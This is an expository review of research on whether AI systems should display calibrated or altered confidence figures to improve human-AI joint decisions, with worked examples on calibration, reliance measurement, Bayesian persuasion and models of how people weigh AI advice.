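# Changing the Confidence an AI System Displays to Improve Human Decisions

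## Displayed confidence, calibration and joint decisions

Many AI systems that advise people also show how likely the advice is to be right, using a percentage, a coloured bar or a phrase such as "probably". This *displayed confidence* is meant to help users decide how far to rely on the system. The usual rule is that it should equal the system's *honest estimate*, its best calibrated probability of being right. Since 2022, some researchers have argued that people can make better decisions when shown a different figure, because they underweight the honest one, misread it, or combine it badly with what they already think.

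Suppose a person has to say whether a painting in a photograph is Renaissance or Baroque. She answers "Renaissance" and moves a slider to show that she is fairly sure. The AI then answers "Baroque, 80% confident", and she may keep or change her answer. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) ran experiments of this kind with paintings, city photographs, sarcastic comments and census records, but showed the advice as a marker on the participant's own slider.

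An image classifier computes a probability for every possible answer as part of its prediction, so producing a figure like 80% takes no extra work. A chatbot has several signals of confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes the probabilities a language model assigns to its own words, the confidence it states when asked ("I am 80% sure"), and the hedges and refusals in its ordinary prose. These signals can disagree, and users normally see only the text.

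### Calibration

A system is calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives confidence p, a fraction p turn out as predicted. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions at 0.8, about 80 should be right. In symbols,

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1,}$$

where Ŷ is the system's answer, Y the true one and P̂ the confidence. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, use the weather as their example. If a model gives a 90% chance of rain on a set of days and only 70% of those days turn out wet, the model is overconfident.

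Calibration is a property of a group of cases. It can't be measured on one case, such as a single painting, because the AI's answer there is either right or wrong. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines calibration relative to a way of grouping cases. A system can be calibrated over all its cases but badly miscalibrated within some groups. *Multicalibration* is the stronger property of being calibrated within each of several specified groups as well as overall.

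The usual summary number is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the cases into M groups with similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of the N cases:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(m) - \mathrm{conf}(m)\bigr|$$

Here is the calculation for 100 invented pieces of advice, with an inflated figure beside the honest one.

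| Honest estimate | Cases | Advice right | Accuracy | Inflated figure | Gap (points) | Gap × share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% | 69% | 9.2 | 3.7 |
| 80% | 40 | 32 | 80% | 94% | 14.1 | 5.6 |
| 95% | 20 | 19 | 95% | 99.7% | 4.7 | 0.9 |

The honest estimates match the accuracy in every row, so their ECE is zero. The inflated figures have an ECE of about 10 points, which papers usually write as 0.10. Each inflated figure comes from doubling the honest estimate's *log-odds*, the logarithm of p/(1−p). Doubling the log-odds squares the odds, so 4 to 1 (80%) becomes 16 to 1 (94%). Any function that turns the honest estimate into the displayed confidence is a *confidence transformation*.

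For comparison, the rain-forecasting network that Nizri and colleagues trained had an ECE of 0.089. Adjusting its confidence figures with a standard recalibration method reduced the ECE to 0.008 and barely changed accuracy, which went from 79.5% to 79.7%.

ECE has known weaknesses. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that its value depends on how answers are grouped. A system can also bring its ECE close to zero by displaying its overall accuracy with every answer. In the table, this would mean displaying 75% in all 100 cases. That figure would be perfectly calibrated, but it would not help the user tell which advice to doubt.

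### Discrimination

The constant 75% lacks *discrimination*, which is how well confidence separates right advice from wrong, regardless of the exact confidence values. The common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, explain it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong prediction are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets won, with ties counting as half. A coin flip scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

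The 75 right and 25 wrong answers in the table make 1,875 such pairs, and AUROC is 0.69 for both the honest and the inflated figures. Doubling the log-odds is a strictly increasing transformation, so higher honest estimates always get higher displayed figures, equal estimates stay equal, and every bet ends as it did before. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves that such transformations leave AUROC unchanged. The exception is a transformation that merges different values, which creates ties and can alter the score. If the display used the single phrase "very likely" for both the 80% and the 95% rows, AUROC would fall to 0.66.

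Discrimination allows a person and an AI to do better together than either does alone. Suppose the user would be right 65% of the time in every row of the table, and knows it. She should keep her own answer where the AI's figure is 60% and follow the advice at 80% and 95%. Her *joint accuracy*, the accuracy of her final decisions after seeing the advice, is then 77%, against 65% for her alone and 75% for the AI alone. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, build a general model on this switching rule and show that a less accurate AI with better discrimination can support better final decisions than a more accurate AI with worse discrimination. In their experiment with 110 people, who had to pick out the most common colour among moving dots, better discrimination in the AI's confidence improved the final answers.

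### How experiments measure reliance

In most experiments on reliance, as in the painting example, participants answer a question, receive advice and then can revise their answer. The design comes from older research on how people take advice from each other, where it is called the judge-advisor framework (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*). Raees and Papangelis (2026) found it in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Many experimenters also ask for the participant's *own confidence*, which is confidence in the first answer before any advice appears. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) measured it on a seven-point scale. In the experiments of Vodrahalli and colleagues, each participant answered 32 two-option questions, knew that the advice was right about 80% of the time, and got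 no feedback on individual questions.

The first answer is there for a reason. Someone who ends up agreeing with the AI may have thought the same all along, in which case the advice did nothing. *Reliance* is how far the final decision follows the advice, and an experimenter can observe it only where the first answer and the advice differ. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four outcomes that matter when one of the two is right:

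| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct reliance on the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Underreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance |

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two ratios that summarise such a table. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the user corrected the answer. *Relative self-reliance* is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the user kept the answer. A cruder measure, the *switch fraction*, is the share of all initial disagreements in which the user switched to the AI's answer, whether or not that answer was right.

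Papers define overreliance differently. Ten of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use a broader definition that counts every final answer matching wrong advice, even if the user already held that answer before seeing the advice. Overreliance rates from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

Joint accuracy is easier to compare but doesn't show where the errors come from. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) were right 37.0% of the time alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, although the experimenters had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time. They missed most of the possible gain, which suggests considerable underreliance. Increases in joint accuracy can also be misleading, because when the AI is far more accurate than the participants, almost anything that makes them follow it more often will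 raise joint accuracy, even if they also follow more of its mistakes.

The evidence is also limited because 20 of the 22 studies used laypeople or crowd workers, and seven simulated the AI. The design suits a single prediction better than a conversation. A chatbot's answer may be partly right, and its influence may build up over many turns. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that there is therefore often no single moment when the user accepts or rejects the chatbot's advice.

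### The usual rule and the challenge to it

Guo and colleagues argued that calibrated confidence helps users judge when to trust a network, because people have "a natural cognitive intuition for probabilities". If the user in the worked example takes the inflated figures at face value, the 69% in the top row is higher than her own 65%, so she follows the AI in every case and her joint accuracy drops from 77% to 75%. The view that displayed confidence should be calibrated remains standard, and *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) states that appropriate reliance requires well-calibrated AI confidence. However, developers report little about whether their models meet this standard. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results.

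The argument assumes that people read 80% as 80% and weigh it correctly against their own judgement. If they don't, the result can reverse. Suppose the same user is wary of machines and switches to the AI's answer only when it displays more than 90% confidence. With calibrated figures, she switches only in the bottom row, and her overall accuracy is 71%. With inflated figures, she also switches in the middle row, where the AI is more accurate than she is, and her overall accuracy rises to 77%.

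In 2022, Vodrahalli and colleagues reported that participants made better decisions when an AI appeared more confident than it had reason to be. Nalisnick and colleagues cited this result alongside Cao and colleagues' finding that confidence scores helped users whether or not the scores were calibrated. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) gave a different explanation, arguing that a confidence score can be calibrated on average and still mislead a sensible user because it doesn't account for what that user already believes.

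*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) extends the challenge to learning. In its experiment, 300 novices judged how likely white blood cells in images were to be cancerous, before and after practising with a network that was right 94% of the time. During practice, one group saw the network's original probabilities, which were underconfident, another saw recalibrated probabilities, and a third saw only the network's categorical answers. When the participants later worked without the AI, only the group that had seen the underconfident probabilities was better calibrated than before, with its ECE down by 0.046. Its accuracy rose no more than that of the other groups. The result concerns unaided judgement, so it leaves open whether the underconfident probabilities would have improved decisions made with the AI.

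### Changing the figure, the information or the words

Proposals for a better display fall into three kinds, and only one has to depart from the honest estimate. In that kind, the designer inflates or deflates the figure by applying a confidence transformation, such as doubling the log-odds, to every case and every user. If the honest estimates were calibrated, the displayed figures no longer match the system's real probability of being right. A strictly increasing transformation keeps the ranking of cases, and a user who knew the formula could work back to the honest estimate.

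A system can adjust the confidence it displays to what the user already believes and still be calibrated. Suppose that advice displayed at 80% confidence is right in 90% of the cases where the user's first answer agreed with it and in 70% of those where it disagreed, and that the two kinds of case are equally common. A system with access to the user's first answer can display 90% in the first kind of case and 70% in the second. Both figures are calibrated and use more information than the 80% did. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez take a similar approach, aiming for *human-alignment*, which means that the true probability never falls as the AI's confidence and the user's own confidence rise.

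A designer can also keep the system's estimate unchanged and choose words according to how readers interpret them. If readers take "probably" to mean about 60%, a system with an honest estimate of 80% misinforms them by using that word, and a stronger phrase would convey the estimate more accurately. Ibrahim and colleagues note that readers take an unhedged statement as a confident one, so chatbots raise this problem even when nobody has designed a confidence display. Longer explanations can also raise readers' confidence. According to a summary in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), Steyvers and colleagues found in experiments with 301 participants that such explanations made people more confident in an AI's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

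## When a changed confidence figure can help

Whether a different display improves decisions depends on how the user responds to it. In the simplest case, the user and the designer both want the right answer, and the user knows the rule that turns the honest estimate into the displayed confidence. She also revises her beliefs by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. No display helps this user decide better than the honest estimate does.

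### Why an ideal user gains nothing

If a user knows that the system displays 94% whenever its honest estimate is 80%, she reads 94% as 80% and decides as she would have done anyway. The same is true of any one-to-one relabelling. Even swapping 80% and 20% wouldn't affect her decisions, although it would lead everyone who didn't know the rule in the wrong direction.

A coarser display, which puts several estimates under one label, can lower a user's accuracy but not raise it, because a user who sees the exact figures can always ignore the differences between them. In the earlier example, the 100 pieces of advice have honest estimates of 60%, 80% and 95%, and the user is right 65% of the time alone. With exact figures, she follows the advice at 80% and 95% and reaches a joint accuracy of 77%. If the display merges the 60% and 80% cases under a single figure of 70%, that figure is calibrated,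 but she now follows the AI every time and her accuracy drops to 75%. Merging the 80% and 95% cases would leave her accuracy unchanged, because she follows the advice in both.

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) prove in *Calibrated Coarsening* that full disclosure is best for a Bayesian user who shares the designer's goal. The underlying idea, which goes back to the statistician David Blackwell, is that a Bayesian does at least as well on average with a more informative signal, whatever the decision. Xu (2024) uses Blackwell's ranking of signals in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*.

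A changed display can therefore help only if the user departs from this ideal. She may give the advice too little weight. She may misread the figure, for instance by treating small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. She may combine evidence badly, for example by counting a fact twice because both she and the AI relied on it. She may not know the display rule, or she may want something different from what the designer wants.

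Inflating the displayed confidence can help a user who underweights it only if she doesn't know how the figure was changed, or knows but fails to undo the change. A user who knows that 94% stands for 80%, and who gives 80% too little weight, will give 94% just as little. De Clippel and Zhang (2020) show in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* that in many standard models of biased updating, the belief a person reaches depends on how likely the signal was under each hypothesis, whatever its label. Coarsening can change a biased user's decisions even when she knows the rule, because it changes the information she receives.

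### An example in log-odds

Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely at the start. The AI is 80% sure of one and the user is 70% sure of the other. Their evidence is independent, which means that, given the true answer, what one of them has seen says nothing about what the other has seen. Bayes' rule then adds the log-odds. With evidence for the AI's answer counted as positive, the sum is

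$$\ln\frac{0.80}{0.20} - \ln\frac{0.70}{0.30} = 1.386 - 0.847 = 0.539,$$

which corresponds to a probability of 63% that the AI is right. The user should switch.

Now suppose she halves the AI's log-odds before adding them to her own. Her sum is 0.693 − 0.847 = −0.154, or 46% for the AI's answer, so she keeps her own answer. If the display doubles the log-odds and shows 94%, her halving brings the AI's contribution back to 1.386. She arrives at 63% and switches, which raises her chance of being right from 37% to 63%.

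Halving is a special case of a model by the economist David Grether, which raises the strength of evidence to a power. An exponent of one half on the odds halves the log-odds. Measuring how closely real users match this description requires fitting models of how people weigh AI advice. The same stubbornness can also arise when people overrate their own evidence. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that online fact-checkers did this. The remedy is the same for a choice between two answers, because the weights on the user's evidence and the AI's affect the choice only through their ratio.

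### The cost of differences between users

A second user weighs advice correctly and is 90% sure of the opposite answer. The correct log-odds sum is 1.386 − 2.197 = −0.811, which gives the AI's answer a 31% chance of being right, so she should keep her own. If she takes the displayed 94% as the AI's real confidence, she gets 2.773 − 2.197 = 0.576, or 64% for the AI's answer, and wrongly switches to it.

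| User | Own confidence in the opposite answer | Displayed confidence | AI's answer, as she judges it | AI's answer, correctly combined | Her decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the AI's log-odds | 70% | 80% | 46% | 63% | Stays, wrongly |
| Halves the AI's log-odds | 70% | 94% | 63% | 63% | Switches, rightly |
| Weighs advice correctly | 90% | 80% | 31% | 31% | Stays, rightly |
| Weighs advice correctly | 90% | 94% | 64% | 31% | Switches, wrongly |

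The 94% display raises the first user's chance of being right by 26 percentage points but lowers the second user's by 38. If these were the only two kinds of disagreement, the first kind would have to make up more than about 59% of disagreements for the display to improve average accuracy.

A milder inflation, to a displayed 87%, leads both of these users to the right choice but fails for others. A user who halves the log-odds and is 75% sure of the opposite should switch but doesn't, while a user who weighs advice correctly and is 85% sure of the opposite switches when she shouldn't. Any figure above 80% can mislead some people who weigh the advice properly, and any figure below 94% fails to persuade some of those who halve it to switch when they should. A single transformation for a mixed population therefore has to trade these errors against each other.

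Users also differ in what they know about the display. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, model an algorithm that selects a few facts about a case to show a person who shares its designer's goal. A "sophisticated" person knows the selection rule and draws conclusions from what the algorithm left out, while a "naive" one takes the selected facts at face value. The best policy for sophisticated people can do arbitrarily badly with naive ones, and a policy built for naive people can fall arbitrarily far short of what sophisticated ones could have achieved. In a simulation with housing data, showing ten features chosen for each home led to smaller errors than showing all 43.

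### Bayesian persuasion and biased receivers

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) began economists' general theory of choosing what to reveal. A *sender* commits in advance to a signalling rule and cannot distort or hide the resulting signal. A *receiver*, who knows the rule, sees the signal and acts.

In their main example, the sender is a prosecutor and the receiver is a judge. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least 50% likely. An investigation that always uncovered the truth would lead to 30 convictions. The prosecutor gets more convictions with an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminating result then means a 50% chance of guilt, so the judge convicts all 60. She knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation, and the 50% is perfectly calibrated. Yet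 she reaches the right verdict in only 70 cases, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone.

Bayes' rule limits the prosecutor by requiring the judge's beliefs to average out to the 30% she started with. He gains because he wants convictions and she wants correct verdicts. Feng and Tang (2025), in *Persuasive Calibration*, find that such a sender, if allowed a small calibration error, would overstate high probabilities and understate low ones. If the sender and receiver have the same goal and the receiver is Bayesian, full disclosure is again the best rule. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that full disclosure is best whenever the sender's payoff is convex in the receiver's beliefs, meaning that splitting a belief into more extreme ones never lowers the average payoff.

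De Clippel and Zhang extend the theory to receivers who make mistakes. One of their cases is a doctor who has the patient's interests at heart but knows that the patient reacts too little to bad news. The doctor has to choose which tests to run, so that the patient agrees to surgery when it is necessary. The mathematics carries over if the patient's belief is a fixed function of the correct Bayesian belief, which they call a distortion function. For a patient who moves only part of the way from the prior belief μ₀ to the correct belief ν, the function is

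$$D(\nu) = \chi\,\mu_0 + (1-\chi)\,\nu,$$

where χ measures how far she holds back. The doctor works out what the patient would do at D(ν), judges the result by the correct ν, and then solves the problem as for a Bayesian.

The best display rule therefore depends on both the receiver's bias and the decision. De Clippel and Zhang prove that no two different biases of this sort can be ranked by how well the sender does across all problems, provided each distortion function is one-to-one. This holds even when one of the receivers is Bayesian. A prosecutor who only wants convictions always prefers a judge who underreacts less to evidence. But in another example, an employee, Abe, wants his manager to give him a project if it is likely to succeed. If she becomes too optimistic, she will give it to Bob, with whom the gains and losses are larger. Abe's expected payoff is 0.25 with a Bayesian manager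 and 0.30 with one who underreacts slightly, because he can give her more accurate evidence without leading her to choose Bob.

A designer who is unsure of the bias can assign probabilities to several distortion functions and maximise the average payoff, or guard against the worst case within some range. Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that preparing for several ways of updating beliefs helped in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*. They trained small language models to persuade simulated decision-makers in cases drawn from historical London trials. Models trained against several updating rules shifted beliefs 2.5% to 12% more than models trained only against Bayesians. This result measures persuasive power and does not show whether the decisions improved.

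### Persuasion in AI-assisted decisions

Pooling only hurts an ideal user, but it can correct one who underweights advice. The earlier user, who is 70% sure of the opposite answer and halves the AI's log-odds, should switch whether the AI's estimate is 80% or 95%, but she switches only at 95%. If the AI gives these two estimates equally often and the display replaces both with their average, 87.5%, she switches in both cases. The merged figure is calibrated, so the designer gets the effect of inflation without displaying a false number. However, differences between users still cause errors. Someone who weighs advice correctly and is 85% sure of the opposite answer should not switch when the AI's estimate is 80%, but the merged figure leads her to do so.

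Dreyfuss and Hoong show that if the designer knows the user's own evidence, some two-level display always beats full disclosure for a biased user. If the designer doesn't know that evidence, the best cut-off is roughly where a person relying on the AI alone would change the decision. They tested this with 150 loan specialists, who approved or denied applications with the help of an AI's repayment score. Those who saw only whether the score was above or below 50% were 4 percentage points more accurate than those who saw the score itself, and 6 points more accurate than those without AI. Cut-offs at 30% and 70% did less well. The specialists differed a great deal. A statistical model predicted that choosing the cut-off for each person would add another 2.5 points, with about 45% of them getting a different cut-off.

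Agarwal and colleagues got a different result when they had people judge whether statements were true. They estimated how often participants decided correctly at each displayed probability. The curve was roughly convex, which implies that showing one figure for cases with different probabilities can't raise average accuracy. Exact figures were therefore the best display for the cases left to people, though a three-level "stoplight" did about as well. This held even though participants underused the AI, so underuse alone doesn't show that a coarser display will help.

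The loan specialists had no useful information beyond the AI's score, so anything that made them follow it more closely was likely to help, and full automation would have done better still. The fact-checkers contributed knowledge of their own, and the best policy was to let the AI decide when it was confident and leave the rest to people. Showing people the AI's confidence figure on those cases added almost nothing. Both experiments used truthful displays, so neither directly tests inflated confidence.

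Pooling can also offset a difference in goals. Xu gives the example of child-protection workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who see a risk score for reports of maltreatment. Suppose the agency wants an investigation whenever the risk exceeds 30%, but a worker who finds investigations burdensome acts only above 50%. If risks of 40% and 70% are equally common, the worker investigates only the 70% group when shown exact scores, but investigates both groups when shown a merged score of 55%. Xu proves that the most informative algorithm may not be the designer's best choice in such cases, even when the designer can take the decision away from the worker.

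### Learning how a user responds

All of these designs assume that the designer knows the user's bias. In *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026) study how a sender could learn a receiver's bias over many encounters by observing only her actions. Their receiver moves a fixed but unknown fraction of the way from her prior to the correct belief. In one example, she starts at 25%, moves 70% of the way, and acts only if her belief reaches 60%. She therefore acts only on evidence that would bring a Bayesian to at least 75%.

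The sender loses little by sending evidence slightly stronger than necessary, because the receiver still takes the desired action, but gains nothing if the evidence is slightly too weak. The method therefore starts with strong evidence and weakens it in small steps until the receiver stops acting. It then returns to the last level that worked and repeats the process with much finer steps. The total loss, compared with a sender who knew the bias from the start, grows only as log log T over T encounters, a quantity that rises by about 0.7 between a thousand encounters and a million.

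This receiver has no evidence of her own, but most users of AI advice do. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026) lets the receiver consult a source that the sender can't see, but assumes that she is Bayesian. When users have both a bias and private evidence, their actions are hard to interpret. The two users in the table both keep their own answers when the AI displays 80%, one because she underweights the advice and the other because she has good reason to keep hers. Asking for their own confidence first would tell them apart, provided their stated confidence is a fair measure of their evidence.

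## Models of how people weigh AI advice

Assuming that users halve the AI's log-odds is convenient. To learn what real users do, researchers fit models that predict a person's final answer from their first answer and the advice they saw. A designer can use such a model to choose a display if its predictions hold for confidence values that users have not yet seen.

### A threshold on own confidence

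The simplest model ignores the AI's confidence. Mahmood, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance*, assume that a person keeps her own answer when her own confidence C is above a threshold τ, and otherwise takes the AI's:

$$\text{final answer} = \begin{cases} \text{own answer} & \text{if } C > \tau \\ \text{AI's answer} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

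If the threshold is 75%, a user who is 70% sure of their own answer adopts the AI's answer whether the AI displays 55% or 99% confidence. The model therefore can't predict the effect of changing the displayed confidence, but it can identify the cases in which the AI's answer matters. Mahmood and colleagues used it to train an image classifier that gave more weight to images on which people tend to be unsure. In their experiment with 130 people, this classifier was less accurate than a standard one (67% against 73%), but the people it advised were right more often than those advised by the standard one (75% against 68%). On images where the researchers expected people to be confident, the classifier was right only 64% of the time and its users 85%, so they must have rejected many of its mistakes.

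Other data confirm that people's own confidence affects whether they take AI advice, but show no sharp threshold. In *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025) asked 121 people to predict share prices from summaries of company earnings calls. When the AI disagreed, participants adopted its prediction 23% of the time if their own confidence was above the median and 42% of the time if it was below. If everyone had adopted the AI's prediction whenever their confidence fell below the same level, and never otherwise, one of those rates would have been 0% or 100%. The more confident participants adopted the AI's prediction 16% of the time when the researchers described it as 51% accurate, and 30% of the time when they described it as 80% accurate.

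A small exploratory analysis of 206 disagreements in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* found that people became gradually less likely to adopt the AI's answer as their own confidence rose. Each extra point on a five-point confidence scale multiplied the odds of adopting it by 0.58, which would lower a 50% chance to 37%. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) also found that people who were more confident in their own planning submitted written plans that were less similar to the AI's. *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) still uses a confidence threshold, but assumes that people below it follow the AI only with a probability that depends on their trust in it.

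### Whether to change an answer, and by how much

Vodrahalli and colleagues found that people left their response unchanged about half the time after seeing the advice. Their *activation-integration model* therefore has two stages. The activation stage gives the probability that a person changes her response at all. The integration stage predicts how far she moves, and in which direction, if she does. They fitted both stages to 7,871 responses:

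| Task | Participants | Responses changed | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 68 | 52% | 63.7% | 75.5% |
| Cities | 79 | 56% | 70.7% | 77.1% |
| Sarcasm | 49 | 35% | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Census | 50 | 48% | 70.1% | 73.6% |

The researchers produced the advice by averaging earlier participants' answers rather than using a trained AI. This made the advice less confident on harder questions, as a real system's advice would tend to be.

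Each stage is a small neural network with 12 inputs, two hidden layers of 24 and 12 units, and one output. Five inputs describe the two opinions: the person's own confidence, the confidence of the advice, whether they agree, and each confidence multiplied by +1 for agreement or −1 for disagreement. The other seven describe the person: age, sex, education, socioeconomic status, programming experience, how often she uses AI, and whether she expects the AI or an average person to do better on the task.

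The integration stage uses the slider's scale, which runs from −1 for one answer to 1 for the other, with 0 for complete uncertainty. A person who is 70% sure of "Renaissance" is 0.4 from the middle. If the advice moves her to 0.1 on the "Baroque" side, her position has changed by −0.5. The minus sign means that she moved away from her first answer.

The activation network separated responses that changed from those that didn't with an AUROC above 0.81 on people whose data was kept out of training. The integration network accounted for 73% of the variance in the changes on test data (R-squared = 0.73), with a typical error of 0.25, an eighth of the slider's length. The integration network's figures cover only responses that changed, so they overstate how well the whole model predicts a final answer.

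The integration network predicts the largest changes when confident advice contradicts the user, partly because the scale leaves more room for them. A user at 0.8 can rise by at most 0.2 if the advice agrees with her, but can fall by as much as 1.8 if it doesn't. When the advice agrees, the network predicts the largest gain in confidence for unsure users who see confident advice. The activation network predicts the most changes when confident advice is wrong. It isn't given the right answer, but most first answers in the data were right, so wrong advice usually contradicted them.

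People can lose a lot of confidence in their answer without changing it. Someone whose confidence falls from 95% to 70% keeps her answer despite a 25-point drop, while someone who falls from 55% to 45% changes hers after a drop of only 10 points. Confident users can therefore adjust their confidence more than unsure users do and still adopt the AI's answer less often.

### How people read the displayed figure

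The activation-integration model doesn't separate how a user reads the displayed confidence from how she weighs it against her own view. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, isolated the reading. They showed 200 people a cloud of moving dots with an AI's answer and confidence, and asked whether the AI was right. The dots were equally numerous in each colour, so participants had no useful evidence of their own. The researchers modelled the accuracy v that a person attributes to advice displayed at confidence c as

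$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

Here b is *baseline trust*, the log-odds a user gives the AI when it displays 50%, and w is her *sensitivity* to the displayed confidence. A user who takes displayed confidence at face value has b = 0 and w = 1. If w = 0, she ignores it, and if w is negative, she trusts the AI less as its displayed confidence rises.

At the start of the experiment, the estimated averages were b = 0.60 and w = 0.69. For advice displayed at 80%, the formula gives

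$$0.60 + 0.69 \times 1.386 = 1.556,$$

which corresponds to 83%. The same user reads 50% as 65%, 60% as 71% and 95% as 93%. She overestimates the AI whenever it displays less than about 87%, and underestimates it above that.

For this average reader, inflating an honest 80% would only add to an existing overestimate. The case for inflation then has to rest on how she weighs the AI's answer against her own. The formula has no term for this weighing, but one can add her own log-odds as before. If she is 70% sure of the opposite answer, the sum is 1.556 − 0.847 = 0.709, or 67% for the AI's answer, so she switches without any inflation. The user who halves the AI's log-odds (b = 0, w = 0.5) keeps her own answer in the same case.

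The averages describe few individuals, because the estimated standard deviation of w across participants was 1.8, more than twice its mean. Both parameters also changed as participants got feedback. The full model, which includes this learning, matched 75% of their decisions.

### Combining the advice with one's own judgement

Wang, Lu and Yin (2022), in *Will You Accept the AI Recommendation?*, compared several rules for combining the two confidences. Their 404 participants judged whether borrowers would default on loans, saw an AI's prediction with its calibrated confidence, and got no feedback. Suppose again that the AI is 80% sure and the user is 70% sure of the opposite, so that she gives the AI's answer 30%. The candidate rules produce these results:

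| Rule | Probability for the AI's answer |
|---|---|
| Average the two probabilities | 55% |
| Average their log-odds | 57% |
| Add their log-odds (Bayes' rule for independent evidence) | 63% |
| Halve both log-odds, then add them | 57% |

The last row is one setting of a rule that shrinks both confidences towards 50% before combining them. When there are two possible answers, all these rules always favour the same one, because each treats the AI and the user equally. They differ only in how sure the user ends up, which affects her choice if she sometimes picks the less likely answer.

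The best-fitting model used the shrinking rule and then counted the user's own judgement a second time, when she chose whether to accept the advice. This gives her own opinion extra weight, much as underweighting the AI would. The model performed only as well as a standard logistic regression that used the loan's details and the AI's output. When participants lost 20 points for a wrong answer instead of 5, they behaved as if the AI were less likely to be right and relied more on their own judgement. A model fitted at one level of stakes may therefore fail at another.

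A larger experiment challenges the log-odds approach itself. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) collected 60,252 pairs of beliefs from 377 people. Participants estimated the chance that a person in a photograph was over 21, before and after an AI called it more likely or less likely. Beliefs moved most when the advice contradicted someone who was nearly certain. They moved less when the first estimate was near the middle of the scale, and hardly at all when the advice confirmed a strong belief.

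The log-odds model adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of a person's belief. Adding 1.386 raises a belief of 50% by 30 points, to 80%, but raises a belief of 5% by only 12 points, to 17%. The contraction rule instead moves the belief a fixed fraction of the way towards a target. If the target is 80% and the fraction is 30%, a belief of 50% rises by 9 points and a belief of 5% rises by 22.5. This rule and another, which leaves a belief unchanged if it already fits the advice, both predicted new data better than the log-odds model.

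Kovach and colleagues did not display a confidence figure, so their result may not carry over to percentages. They also tested a log-odds model in which people treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own. They note that a Bayesian model without this restriction could fit almost any pattern. They cite a study by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz in which the restricted model described how radiologists used AI advice on X-rays better than several other models did. Its fitted parameters suggested that the radiologists gave the advice too little weight.

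### Inferring reliance without a first answer

In many workplaces the AI's advice appears together with the problem, and nobody records a first answer. Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, developed a way to infer reliance in this setting. Sixty people sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, with the AI's advice on three quarters of them and without it on the rest. The unaided answers gave estimates of each person's skill and each image's difficulty, and from these the model computes θ, the probability that a person would have been right alone. If she switches to the AI's answer with probability α whenever they disagree, then on images where the AI is right

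$$P(\text{final answer right}) = \theta + (1-\theta)\,\alpha.$$

Suppose people like her would be right on half of such images without advice and are right on 80% with correct advice. If α is the share of her would-be errors in which she adopts the advice instead, then 0.5 + 0.5α = 0.8, so α is 0.6. This is an estimate, because nobody observed her switching.

Tejeda and colleagues estimated α separately for three levels of the user's confidence, four levels of AI confidence and three AI systems of different accuracy. α was highest when the user was unsure, the AI was confident and the system was accurate. A second group of 75 people, who did give a first answer, showed the same pattern. Boidot, a researcher at the French naval academy who has extended the model, argues that its table of switching probabilities needs refinement to explain some unexpected results.

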